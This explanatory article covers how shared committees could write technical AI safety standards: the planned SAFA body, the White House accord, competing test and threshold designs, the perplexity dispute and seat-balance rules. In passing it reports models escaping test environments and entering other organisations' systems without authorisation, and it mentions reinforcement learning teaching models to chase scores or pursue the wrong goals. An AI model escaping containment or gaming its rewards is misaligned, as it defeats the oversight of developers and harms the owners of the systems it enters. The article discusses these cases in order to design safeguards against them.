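# Shared committees for writing technical AI safety standards

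## What a shared standards committee is and who is building one

A technical standard is a written specification, such as a test method, a threshold or a reporting format, that outsiders can use to check compliance. Standards specify the thread on a screw, the fire rating of a door and how phones exchange data. Committees write most standards, and their members often work for competing companies. In AI, a shared committee is a group in which several competing developers write standards together, with or without regulators and outside experts. A developer here means a company or group that trains AI models, and a frontier developer is one that trains the most capable models.

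In September 2026, news came out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body to set safety standards for frontier models. By the end of the month, the heads of six companies had also signed an accord at the White House promising, among other things, to meet and set standards. As of early December 2026, both efforts are still only planned or promised.

### Standards, laws, policies and principles

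People in AI policy use the word "standard" loosely, often for any rule that sounds strict. One problem a standard might address came up in 2026, when several developers disclosed that models had got out of the closed environments in which staff were testing them. Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents too. If everyone agreed that this should stop, what they wrote down could take several quite different forms.

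A statement of principles would be a sentence like "models should not hack into systems in unintended ways". No auditor could show that a company had violated it, because it doesn't define "unintended" or specify how hard anyone has to look. A company's own safety policy can be much more exact. For example, the company might commit to running each new model on an isolated network and holding back the release if the model reaches the internet. But the company that wrote the policy also judges whether it has complied, and it can rewrite the policy next quarter. A rival may use a different network, different tasks and a different definition of failure, so nobody can compare their results.

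A law binds every company in its scope and usually carries penalties. But legislators tend to write general duties, such as "take reasonable measures to contain models during testing", because they rarely have the technical detail and cannot amend a statute every few months. A technical standard would specify how to build the isolated network, which tasks to give the model, how many runs to make, what event counts as an escape and how to write up the result. The standard is binding only if something else requires companies to follow it, such as a law that refers to it, a contract or an association's membership rules.

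### From proposal to revision

Formal standards bodies mostly follow some version of the same sequence. Take the containment test as an invented example.

A member of the committee submits a proposal with a title, a scope and a reason for doing the work, and the committee decides whether to take it on. A small working group of specialists then writes the working draft. The group has to turn the general worry into a test with specific numbers, such as 200 runs in which the model must never reach an outside address to pass.

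Members comment on the draft clause by clause, usually proposing replacement wording, and the working group has to address each comment. A developer might object that 200 runs of a long task cost too much. An academic might answer that 200 is too few, since a model that escapes once in every 500 runs would still pass about two-thirds of the time. The committee has to choose a number even though both objections are valid.

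The committee then votes on the draft. Most formal bodies look for consensus, defined as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important interest. This doesn't require unanimity, so one company that dislikes the run count can be outvoted. But if every cloud provider keeps objecting that nobody can build the network in the draft, the committee may not have consensus even if it has enough votes.

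After a successful ballot, the body publishes the standard. The standard has little effect until it is adopted, which happens when a regulator refers to it in a rule or a large buyer requires its suppliers to comply. The last stage is revision, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years. ISO usually takes about three years to get from a proposal to a published standard, while frontier developers release new models every few months.

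Somebody has to run all this. The secretariat is the staff or member organisation that handles the committee's paperwork, timetable and ballots.

### The bodies that already exist

Several organisations already write AI standards or something close to them. One is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI that ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, not companies, but developers' employees sit in the national delegations.

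CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee, and its main job is to write harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way.

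In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, publishes test methods and guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with their developers.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest developers have come to a committee of their own. In the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, hardly any model meets that definition for long, because it becomes an existing model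 once it is released, so in practice the founders were left to judge who qualified. They also planned an advisory board, a charter and an executive board, and said they would consult governments and civil society on the design.

The Frontier Model Forum now describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, and one of its three mandates is to identify best practices and support standards development. It has published a technical report on frontier capability assessments, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or mount an advanced cyberattack. The Forum calls the report "a snapshot of current practices", and the report does not set a standard that developers must meet.

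### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The push for a firmer arrangement grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded body that would test the most powerful models before release. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already discussing the idea privately before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two.

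*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted an industry-led group under federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributed this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, pointed to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be true. The White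 House also told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If 李's account is right, that condition gave Zuckerberg and Huang considerable leverage.

The stalled draft is separate from the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, which did not create a standards body. The June order lets developers volunteer their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and federal agencies are to develop benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that the order also explicitly rules out being read as authority for mandatory licensing.

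The reports agree on what SAFA would do:

- support the outside organisations that test models before deployment
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how the companies' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice
- set qualifications for the independent auditors who evaluate models and developers

李 adds that SAFA would write the criteria and benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. These and the incident guidelines are ordinary technical standards. Setting auditor qualifications is closer to licensing a profession. Turning vague commitments into workable ones may or may not produce technical standards, depending on how much detail the companies will accept.

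The companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. Under the reported plan, SAFA would also be an industry body that writes rules, but no government agency would oversee it. Stan observed that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Some company representatives hope for a relationship with the government later.

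In September, members of the working group were also debating whether SAFA should run safety and capability tests itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to do additional evaluations. Nobody had settled how the two would divide the testing or whether they would duplicate each other's work.

The group had not fixed its membership rules either. 李 reported that the group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold. A company could then be subject to a threshold it had no part in writing. Some people in the industry feared this, especially for open-source developers, and the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel".

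The working group had discussed candidates but had not yet approached some of them. For chief executive, it considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

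OpenAI's statement of 15 September is first-hand, but it confirms only joint work on an idea. Almost everything else, including the name, functions and launch date, comes from anonymous sources cited by a single outlet, and later articles mostly repeat its report. No first-hand source confirms that SAFA had launched by early December 2026, but the target window runs into 2027, so the companies are not yet late.

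One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the new body would solve much. According to 李, this person objected that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up another institution.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after SAFA's name came out, Trump and six executives from a different set of companies signed a different kind of commitment, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI from that day. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Lists of the signatories vary because xAI is now part of SpaceX, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed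 accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* explained.

The accord began with Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, dated the idea to a state dinner the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner, then with Huang about principles that the big companies could all accept, and sent a draft to other executives before the meeting. Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition reportedly helped to stall the draft order, thus also organised the alternative to it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Of these, Microsoft is the notable non-signatory because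 it co-founded the Frontier Model Forum.

The accord has four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent external auditor. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, and acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the steps into law. Some companies were already doing parts of what the accord describes.

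None of it had a date until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies. The White House then published deadlines, which CNA (2026) and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
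| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board | 31 January 2027 |

The last item is only an aim, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

The dates make the accord more than a statement of principles. Anyone will be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, if the companies disclose it. But the accord is still a pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Most standards carry no penalties of their own either, so the accord differs from a standard mainly in lacking a specification.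 The "minimum internal standards" due in January are internal, so the six companies can write six different sets and all meet the deadline.

This matters most for the auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord leaves open who will choose them and what standards they will apply. Their task is to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, and without a shared specification they can only go by the company's own intentions. An auditor could then truthfully report that a weak control works as intended. SAFA's planners have in mind the sort of work that would supply the missing criteria, and the signatories could in principle also write them at their promised meetings. Those meetings would include Meta and Nvidia, which are not among SAFA's planners, but the reports so far mention no seats, voting rule or secretariat for the meetings.

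A third group made a similar promise in November 2026, when ten AI companies and six governments, including Canada and France, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" and agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed.

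## Deciding what the committee standardises and how often it revises

Several companies and governments promised common standards in 2026, but hardly any said what the standards would cover. A committee has to settle that in its mandate before drafting begins, because "safety" could mean anything from the format of an incident report to a limit on how capable models may become.

### The technical part and the choice about risk

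Proposals for frontier AI repeatedly cover the same five subjects. Engineers can settle part of each by measurement, but the rest depends on how much risk people will accept.

| Subject | Technical part | Choice about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the standard covers | A measure that gives the same answer whoever applies it | Which models may go unexamined |
| How to test a capability | Tasks, tools, number of attempts, scoring | How hard testers must try to bring out the worst a model can do |
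| What result triggers safeguards | Calculating the result and its margin of error | How much capability to tolerate without safeguards |
| How developers report incidents | Definitions, format, a workable deadline | How serious a near miss must be before outsiders hear of it |
| Who may audit | The skills and access that the work requires | How close a financial tie to the developer is tolerable |

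Testing alone can't settle which score on a set of hacking tasks should trigger safeguards. Suppose tests showed that models which solve 20% of the tasks can usually break into a small company's network. Someone would still have to decide how many break-ins are acceptable in exchange for releasing a useful model three months earlier. Developers would bear most of the burden of a low trigger, but a high one would harm the people whose networks get attacked.

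A committee of developers is competent to design the test, but it has no special claim to choose the pass threshold. It could write the method and leave the threshold to someone else, such as a regulator that approves the standard. If it chooses the threshold itself, it should at least publish its reasons separately from the technical reasoning, so that outsiders can dispute the judgement about risk without redoing the engineering. An unexplained threshold just above the members' current scores is a bad sign.

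### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis's July 2026 proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, led to the talks about SAFA and is more specific about a mandate than anything reported about SAFA since. It called for one US body to write tests for frontier models, decide which models have to take them, and run the tests, with federal agencies and national laboratories helping on national security. No such body existed in June, when the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

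The body would first choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score, and set thresholds for them. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had published it openly. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

The usual alternative is to count the computing operations used in training. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on figures from the company's chief science officer. Benchmarks would catch capable models trained with less computing. But a developer knows its computing budget before training starts and learns the benchmark score only afterwards, when staff may already be using the model. Somebody also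 has to run the qualifying benchmarks on models whose developers would rather stay exempt. Hassabis expects developers to want the frontier label for its prestige, which might motivate a start-up looking for investors more than a company that wants to avoid a month's delay.

His plan to update the thresholds "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities" could exempt models that are still dangerous. If the thresholds rise with the best models, a model that needed review last year drops out of scope this year, even though it could help someone build a weapon just as well as before. The committee needs fixed thresholds for known dangers, although moving ones make sense for finding new dangers at the frontier.

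Developers would share frontier models with the body "up to 30 days before release", voluntarily at first. Thirty days is a maximum in that wording, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the same proposal as testing "at least 30 days" before release, which is much stricter. A review that only has to precede public release may also come too late for incidents like the model escapes of 2026, which happened during testing.

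The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and could look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass guardrails. The body would update them "perhaps quarterly to start" and drop saturated benchmarks, on which models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is one example of a benchmark that became saturated. When researchers published it in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model can't get much above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

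Developers would help write the tests at first. Later the body would build its own held-out tests, whose tasks developers never see, because a company that knows the tasks can train its model to do well on them without changing much else. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could find the errors in MMLU because they could read the questions, while a developer that fails a secret test can't check whether the questions were sound. As a compromise, the body could publish its method and keep each batch of tasks secret until it retires that batch.

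Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", passing it would become a condition of deployment in the United States. Hassabis did not define either word or name who would decide. Developers who expect the requirement to hurt them would have a reason to keep finding that the protocol isn't ready. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but asked for independent audits and "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory scheme. The roadmap could simply set a date, or a number of completed reviews, after which the requirement takes effect unless someone outside the industry postpones it.

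Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development, which is a very different power from writing a test. If a committee has both powers, members will treat every technical vote as partly a vote on whether to slow their own business.

### Separating the functions

Nine days after Hassabis published, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy objected to putting so much in one place. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they proposed separating specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation from the outset, in both structure and funding. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

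In their design, a body that takes no industry money defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers fund and help build the shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a public-interest record then evaluate the models. The suggestion is to pair RAND, for its national security expertise, with a civil-rights organisation such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, to coordinate existing evaluators in governments, non-profits and universities.

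Dividing the work on a containment test among three organisations would make it easier to report a bad definition. One would define what counts as an escape, another would build the isolated network, and a third would run the models on it. If a model passed and later escaped, the third organisation could report that the definition was bad because it didn't write it, whereas a body that did all three jobs would have to admit its own mistake.

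The split would slow down fixes, because a tester who finds a broken task has to ask another organisation to repair it. That is awkward if the tests change every quarter. The split would also require more experts, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. A committee that can't find neutral funding for everything can still follow the cheaper half of the advice by writing specifications and leaving the evaluations to others. This option remains open to SAFA's planners, who were still debating in September whether to run tests themselves.

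The article also recommends tying funding to access in a single agreement lasting several years, so that developers could not quietly withdraw either one. The access would include internal models that developers have not deployed, which would close the gap left by Hassabis's focus on release.

Their advice on what to certify is harder to follow. They want bodies to certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's result on one benchmark, because a developer may change the model the following week. A process clause might require a developer to rerun a set of tests after every major update and keep the logs. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange, took a similar approach in standards it proposed to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposed standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting,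 according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

A company can follow such a process faithfully and still release a dangerous model, unless some step can stop the release. That step needs a test result and a numerical threshold to compare it with.

### A worked test clause

Suppose a committee wants developers to add safeguards to any model that is too good at breaking into computer systems. It drafts a limit of 20% success on 200 held-out tasks. A model that solves 34 of them scores 17% and seems to pass.

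But the 200 tasks are only a sample of those the committee could have written, and the model might have solved 28 or 41 of another 200. The 95% confidence interval, using the Wilson formula, runs from about 12% to 23%. Roughly speaking, the result is compatible with any underlying success rate in that range. The model passes if only the score has to be below 20%, but fails if the upper end of the interval does too. Unless the committee writes one of these rules into the clause, the developer and the auditor can each pick the reading they prefer.

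| Rule for a 20% limit on 200 tasks | Most tasks a model can solve and still pass |
|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval must be below 20% | 28 |
| The score must be no higher than 20% | 40 |
| The lower end of the interval must be no higher than 20% | 51 |

If passing depends on the score alone, a model with an underlying success rate of 23% passes about 18% of the time by luck. That chance rises to about 62% if its developer can take the test on five fresh sets of tasks and report the best result, so the clause also has to limit retries. If passing depends on the upper end of the score's confidence interval, chance works against the developer, and a model with an underlying rate of 17% would pass only about 15% of the time. Using more tasks helps, since a score of 17% would meet this stricter rule on a test of about 700 tasks.

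Deciding whether uncertainty in a test score counts for or against the developer is a choice about risk, though it looks like a statistical detail. The confidence interval around the score covers only chance variation in which tasks were selected. It doesn't cover the effect of giving the model poor tools or a single attempt at each task, so the committee also has to specify the tools and the number of attempts.

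Published capability scores raise the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If a standard set a trigger at 155, the model would fall below it under a rule that used the listed score but above it under a rule that used the top of the interval.

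### The dispute over perplexity

A committee also has to choose what to measure. An argument between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 over limits on capability itself showed how much can depend on that choice.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 options.

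Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This is his main argument for using loss as the measure, because benchmarks only test for abilities that someone has thought of. Developers would stop at an agreed loss until they reached a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to reading the model's written chain of thought.

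OpenAI adopted the idea in its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already linked it to the White House accord's promise of shared standards. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

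Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and this can add a great deal of capability without changing the loss. IT之家 reported Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

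| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

A loss limit would bind a developer that improves its models through larger pretraining runs before one that relies on reinforcement learning. It would also give developers a reason to switch to reinforcement learning, which might be riskier. Kaplan warned that badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. A limit on the capability score would treat the two routes more equally, but rivals could hardly accept a limit that only Anthropic can calculate. Anthropic's version of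 the index uses mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

OpenAI's figures have a similar problem, because Pachocki measured loss on the company's internal codebase. A committee could test every developer on a secret text of its own. Even then, scores would vary with how a developer splits text into tokens and what data it trains on, as thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is. They still thought a perplexity limit would be good, though less good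 than other ways of slowing development.

The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had listed the reinforcement-learning problem himself and wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan favoured a mixture that includes capability scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. The evidence favours the mixture, since the table shows that loss alone ranks models in the wrong order. Before adopting any measure, a committee could apply it to every member's past models and publish which ones the measure would have stopped.

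### How often to revise

ISO's five-year review ends in a decision to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. The MMLU benchmark went from hard to nearly saturated between 2020 and 2025, within a single review period. California law provides for an annual review, and Hassabis's quarterly updates would be more frequent still. The pace of progress also changes, so a fixed interval that suits one year may be too long for the next. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

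Some parts of a standard need revising less often than others. An incident report form doesn't go out of date in three months, and companies that have built software around it will resent changes. A committee could replace test tasks every quarter, reconsider thresholds every year and leave definitions and formats alone for longer. It could also commit to an early revision if an incident exposes a gap in the standard or if the best models solve, say, 80% of the tasks.

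Quarterly revision creates problems of its own. If reviews last 30 days and begin at random times, about a third of them will be under way when the standard changes, so the committee has to specify which version applies. New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, and the committee can only find out by running some older models on both sets. Every revision is also another chance to loosen the standard. If thresholds tend to rise shortly before a member releases a model, the committee is probably adjusting the standard to suit that model.

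### A test of strictness

The committee can test any draft by checking whether at least one member's current practice would fail it. If none would, the standard requires nothing new of the companies that wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum's "snapshot of current practices" would do poorly on this test, though it was never meant as a requirement. A draft that every member passes can still be useful, because it makes results comparable and stops members from slipping back later, but it shouldn't be counted as a stricter standard.

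Suppose the limit is 20% and three members' models solve 24, 34 and 48 of the 200 hacking tasks (12%, 17% and 24%). If the committee compares the upper end of each model's interval with the limit, two models fail. If it uses the score, one fails, and if it uses the lower end, they all pass. The members could truthfully announce a 20% limit in all three cases.

The comparison should use members' practice from before drafting began. Otherwise, if a company improves in anticipation of the standard, the standard will look weaker than it was. The comparison should also continue after publication, because a strict rule may be enforced leniently. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but used it on no firm in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that deserved the label, according to Kahn.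 The same failure could happen just as easily in AI, because it had nothing to do with the technology.

It also matters which companies fail a standard. If only companies without a seat on the committee fail it, the members have written a standard that constrains their competitors but not themselves.

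## Allocating seats and paying for the work

When only outsiders fail a standard, one likely reason is that none of them had a seat on the committee that wrote it. The choice of members therefore shapes a standard before drafting begins. Participation also depends on money, because a seat is of little use to someone who can't afford to attend.

### Who can have a seat

Membership can be open to anyone with a stake or limited to those the founders accept. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the organisations that write US standards, requires open membership. Under its Essential Requirements (ANSI, 2025), anyone "directly and materially interested" can take part. A committee can't make voting depend on belonging to another organisation or impose undue financial barriers.

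The Frontier Model Forum is closer to a closed group. A closed group can start quickly, and its members can talk freely about dangerous details, which matters if they are writing a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. But companies outside the group have little reason to trust what it produces. An open committee is slower, and a company can try to pack its meetings with new members before a vote. A reasonable compromise would be to open the committee but share hazardous test material only with a few vetted members.

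Seats can belong to individuals, companies or countries. AARST (2026), a US association that writes standards for radon, gives votes to people "serving in an individual capacity" and reveals their affiliations and sponsors on request. An engineer in such a seat can vote against their employer's interests, but the employer still pays their salary. Company seats make the employer's influence more obvious, and they make it easy to limit each company to one vote.

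Large companies can get around country seats, even though these look like the most neutral way to allocate a committee's places. In JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, national standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each one. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* quotes an expert who saw people from seven countries voice similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that they "all have the same line manager". That is one anonymous account, but a former staff member of the European consumer organisation BEUC described the same pattern on the record. A committee with country seats should therefore publish each delegate's employer as well as their country.

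Regulators can vote on a committee, observe it or have no part in it. ANSI lists regulatory agencies among the groups that may form their own voting category. The European Commission is an observer in JTC 21, where it had seven officials registered in February 2026, according to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The officials explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing, would reportedly not include regulators, at least at first.

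Observing seems best for a regulator that must later decide whether to accept the standard. An official who has voted for a draft will find it awkward to reject it later, and an absent regulator can only object once the work is finished. The Commission used its position as an observer in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. A government agency can also run the whole process. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) describes how one of its laboratories does so under ANSI's rules, by polling interested parties instead of convening a committee.

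### The one-third limit

ANSI also requires balance, so that no single interest category dominates a committee. An interest category is a class of members with a similar stake. Committees have to consider at least three: producers, users, and a general-interest category for everyone else. No category should hold a majority of the seats for most standards, or more than one-third for safety-related standards. These limits come from the January 2025 edition of the requirements, which ANSI still applied to accredited organisations in 2026 (ANSI, 2026).

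The limit is flexible. ANSI calls the two figures the historical criteria for balance, and a committee that doesn't meet them must look for more members but doesn't have to remove any. It can also ask ANSI to approve a different formula. Nobody has to check whether one interest dominated the work unless an interested party complains in writing. Some organisations are stricter. IAPMO's *Classification of Committee Members*, which covers committees on plumbing codes, flatly bars any one interest from holding more than a third of the votes.

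Under a firm cap like that, the committee needs two other members for every developer, so six developers could all have seats only if 12 other people were willing to do the work.

A one-third cap on each category's seats can also fail if members in different categories share interests. In a hypothetical 12-member committee writing a safety standard, developers hold four seats, users hold four, and academics and civil society groups share the other four. But two of the four users are cloud companies that own large stakes in the developers. They correctly count as users because they use AI models, but they also lose money if a strict standard delays a release. Members with aligned interests therefore hold six of the 12 seats, even though the committee meets the one-third limit.

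The two cloud companies' seats can decide whether a draft passes. ANSI's example of a consensus rule is approval by two-thirds of those voting. Under this rule, if everyone votes, the four developers can't block a draft that the other eight members support. If the cloud companies vote with the developers, the six of them can block a draft, and they need only two more votes to pass one of their own.

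ANSI's rules partly prevent this. They classify members by the "business or other interests" of their employers or sponsors, and they forbid inventing categories to get round the limit. A stake in a developer is surely a business interest, so a strict committee could already put the cloud companies with the developers. That group would then hold half the seats, and the committee would have to cut it to four or add six unaffiliated members. But the balance rules don't mention shareholdings, so a committee could also leave the two companies where they are. An AI committee would do better to set an explicit threshold, for example by counting anyone as a developer who owns more than 5% of a developer or gets more than 10% of their revenue from one.

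Members' financial ties are a more pressing problem in AI than in plumbing. IAPMO can draw on installers, trade unions and testing laboratories that don't depend on any one manufacturer. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for a handful of developers, invest in them, or sell them evaluations. The one-third rule also works for AI committees, but they probably need different membership categories from the usual ones.

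### Who sits on JTC 21

The best evidence on who takes part in writing AI standards comes from Europe, but even that evidence is poor. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations behind JTC 21, don't publish a list of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates corporate lobbying, therefore compiled its own in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

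The search found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. The group also counted members of the three national AI committees below, using the national bodies' published lists.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia and research | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
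| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | not stated | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | more than half | about 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | not stated | fewer than the branches of Philips |

The national figures may matter more, because national bodies vote on JTC 21's drafts. These figures are also more reliable, because they are based on official lists.

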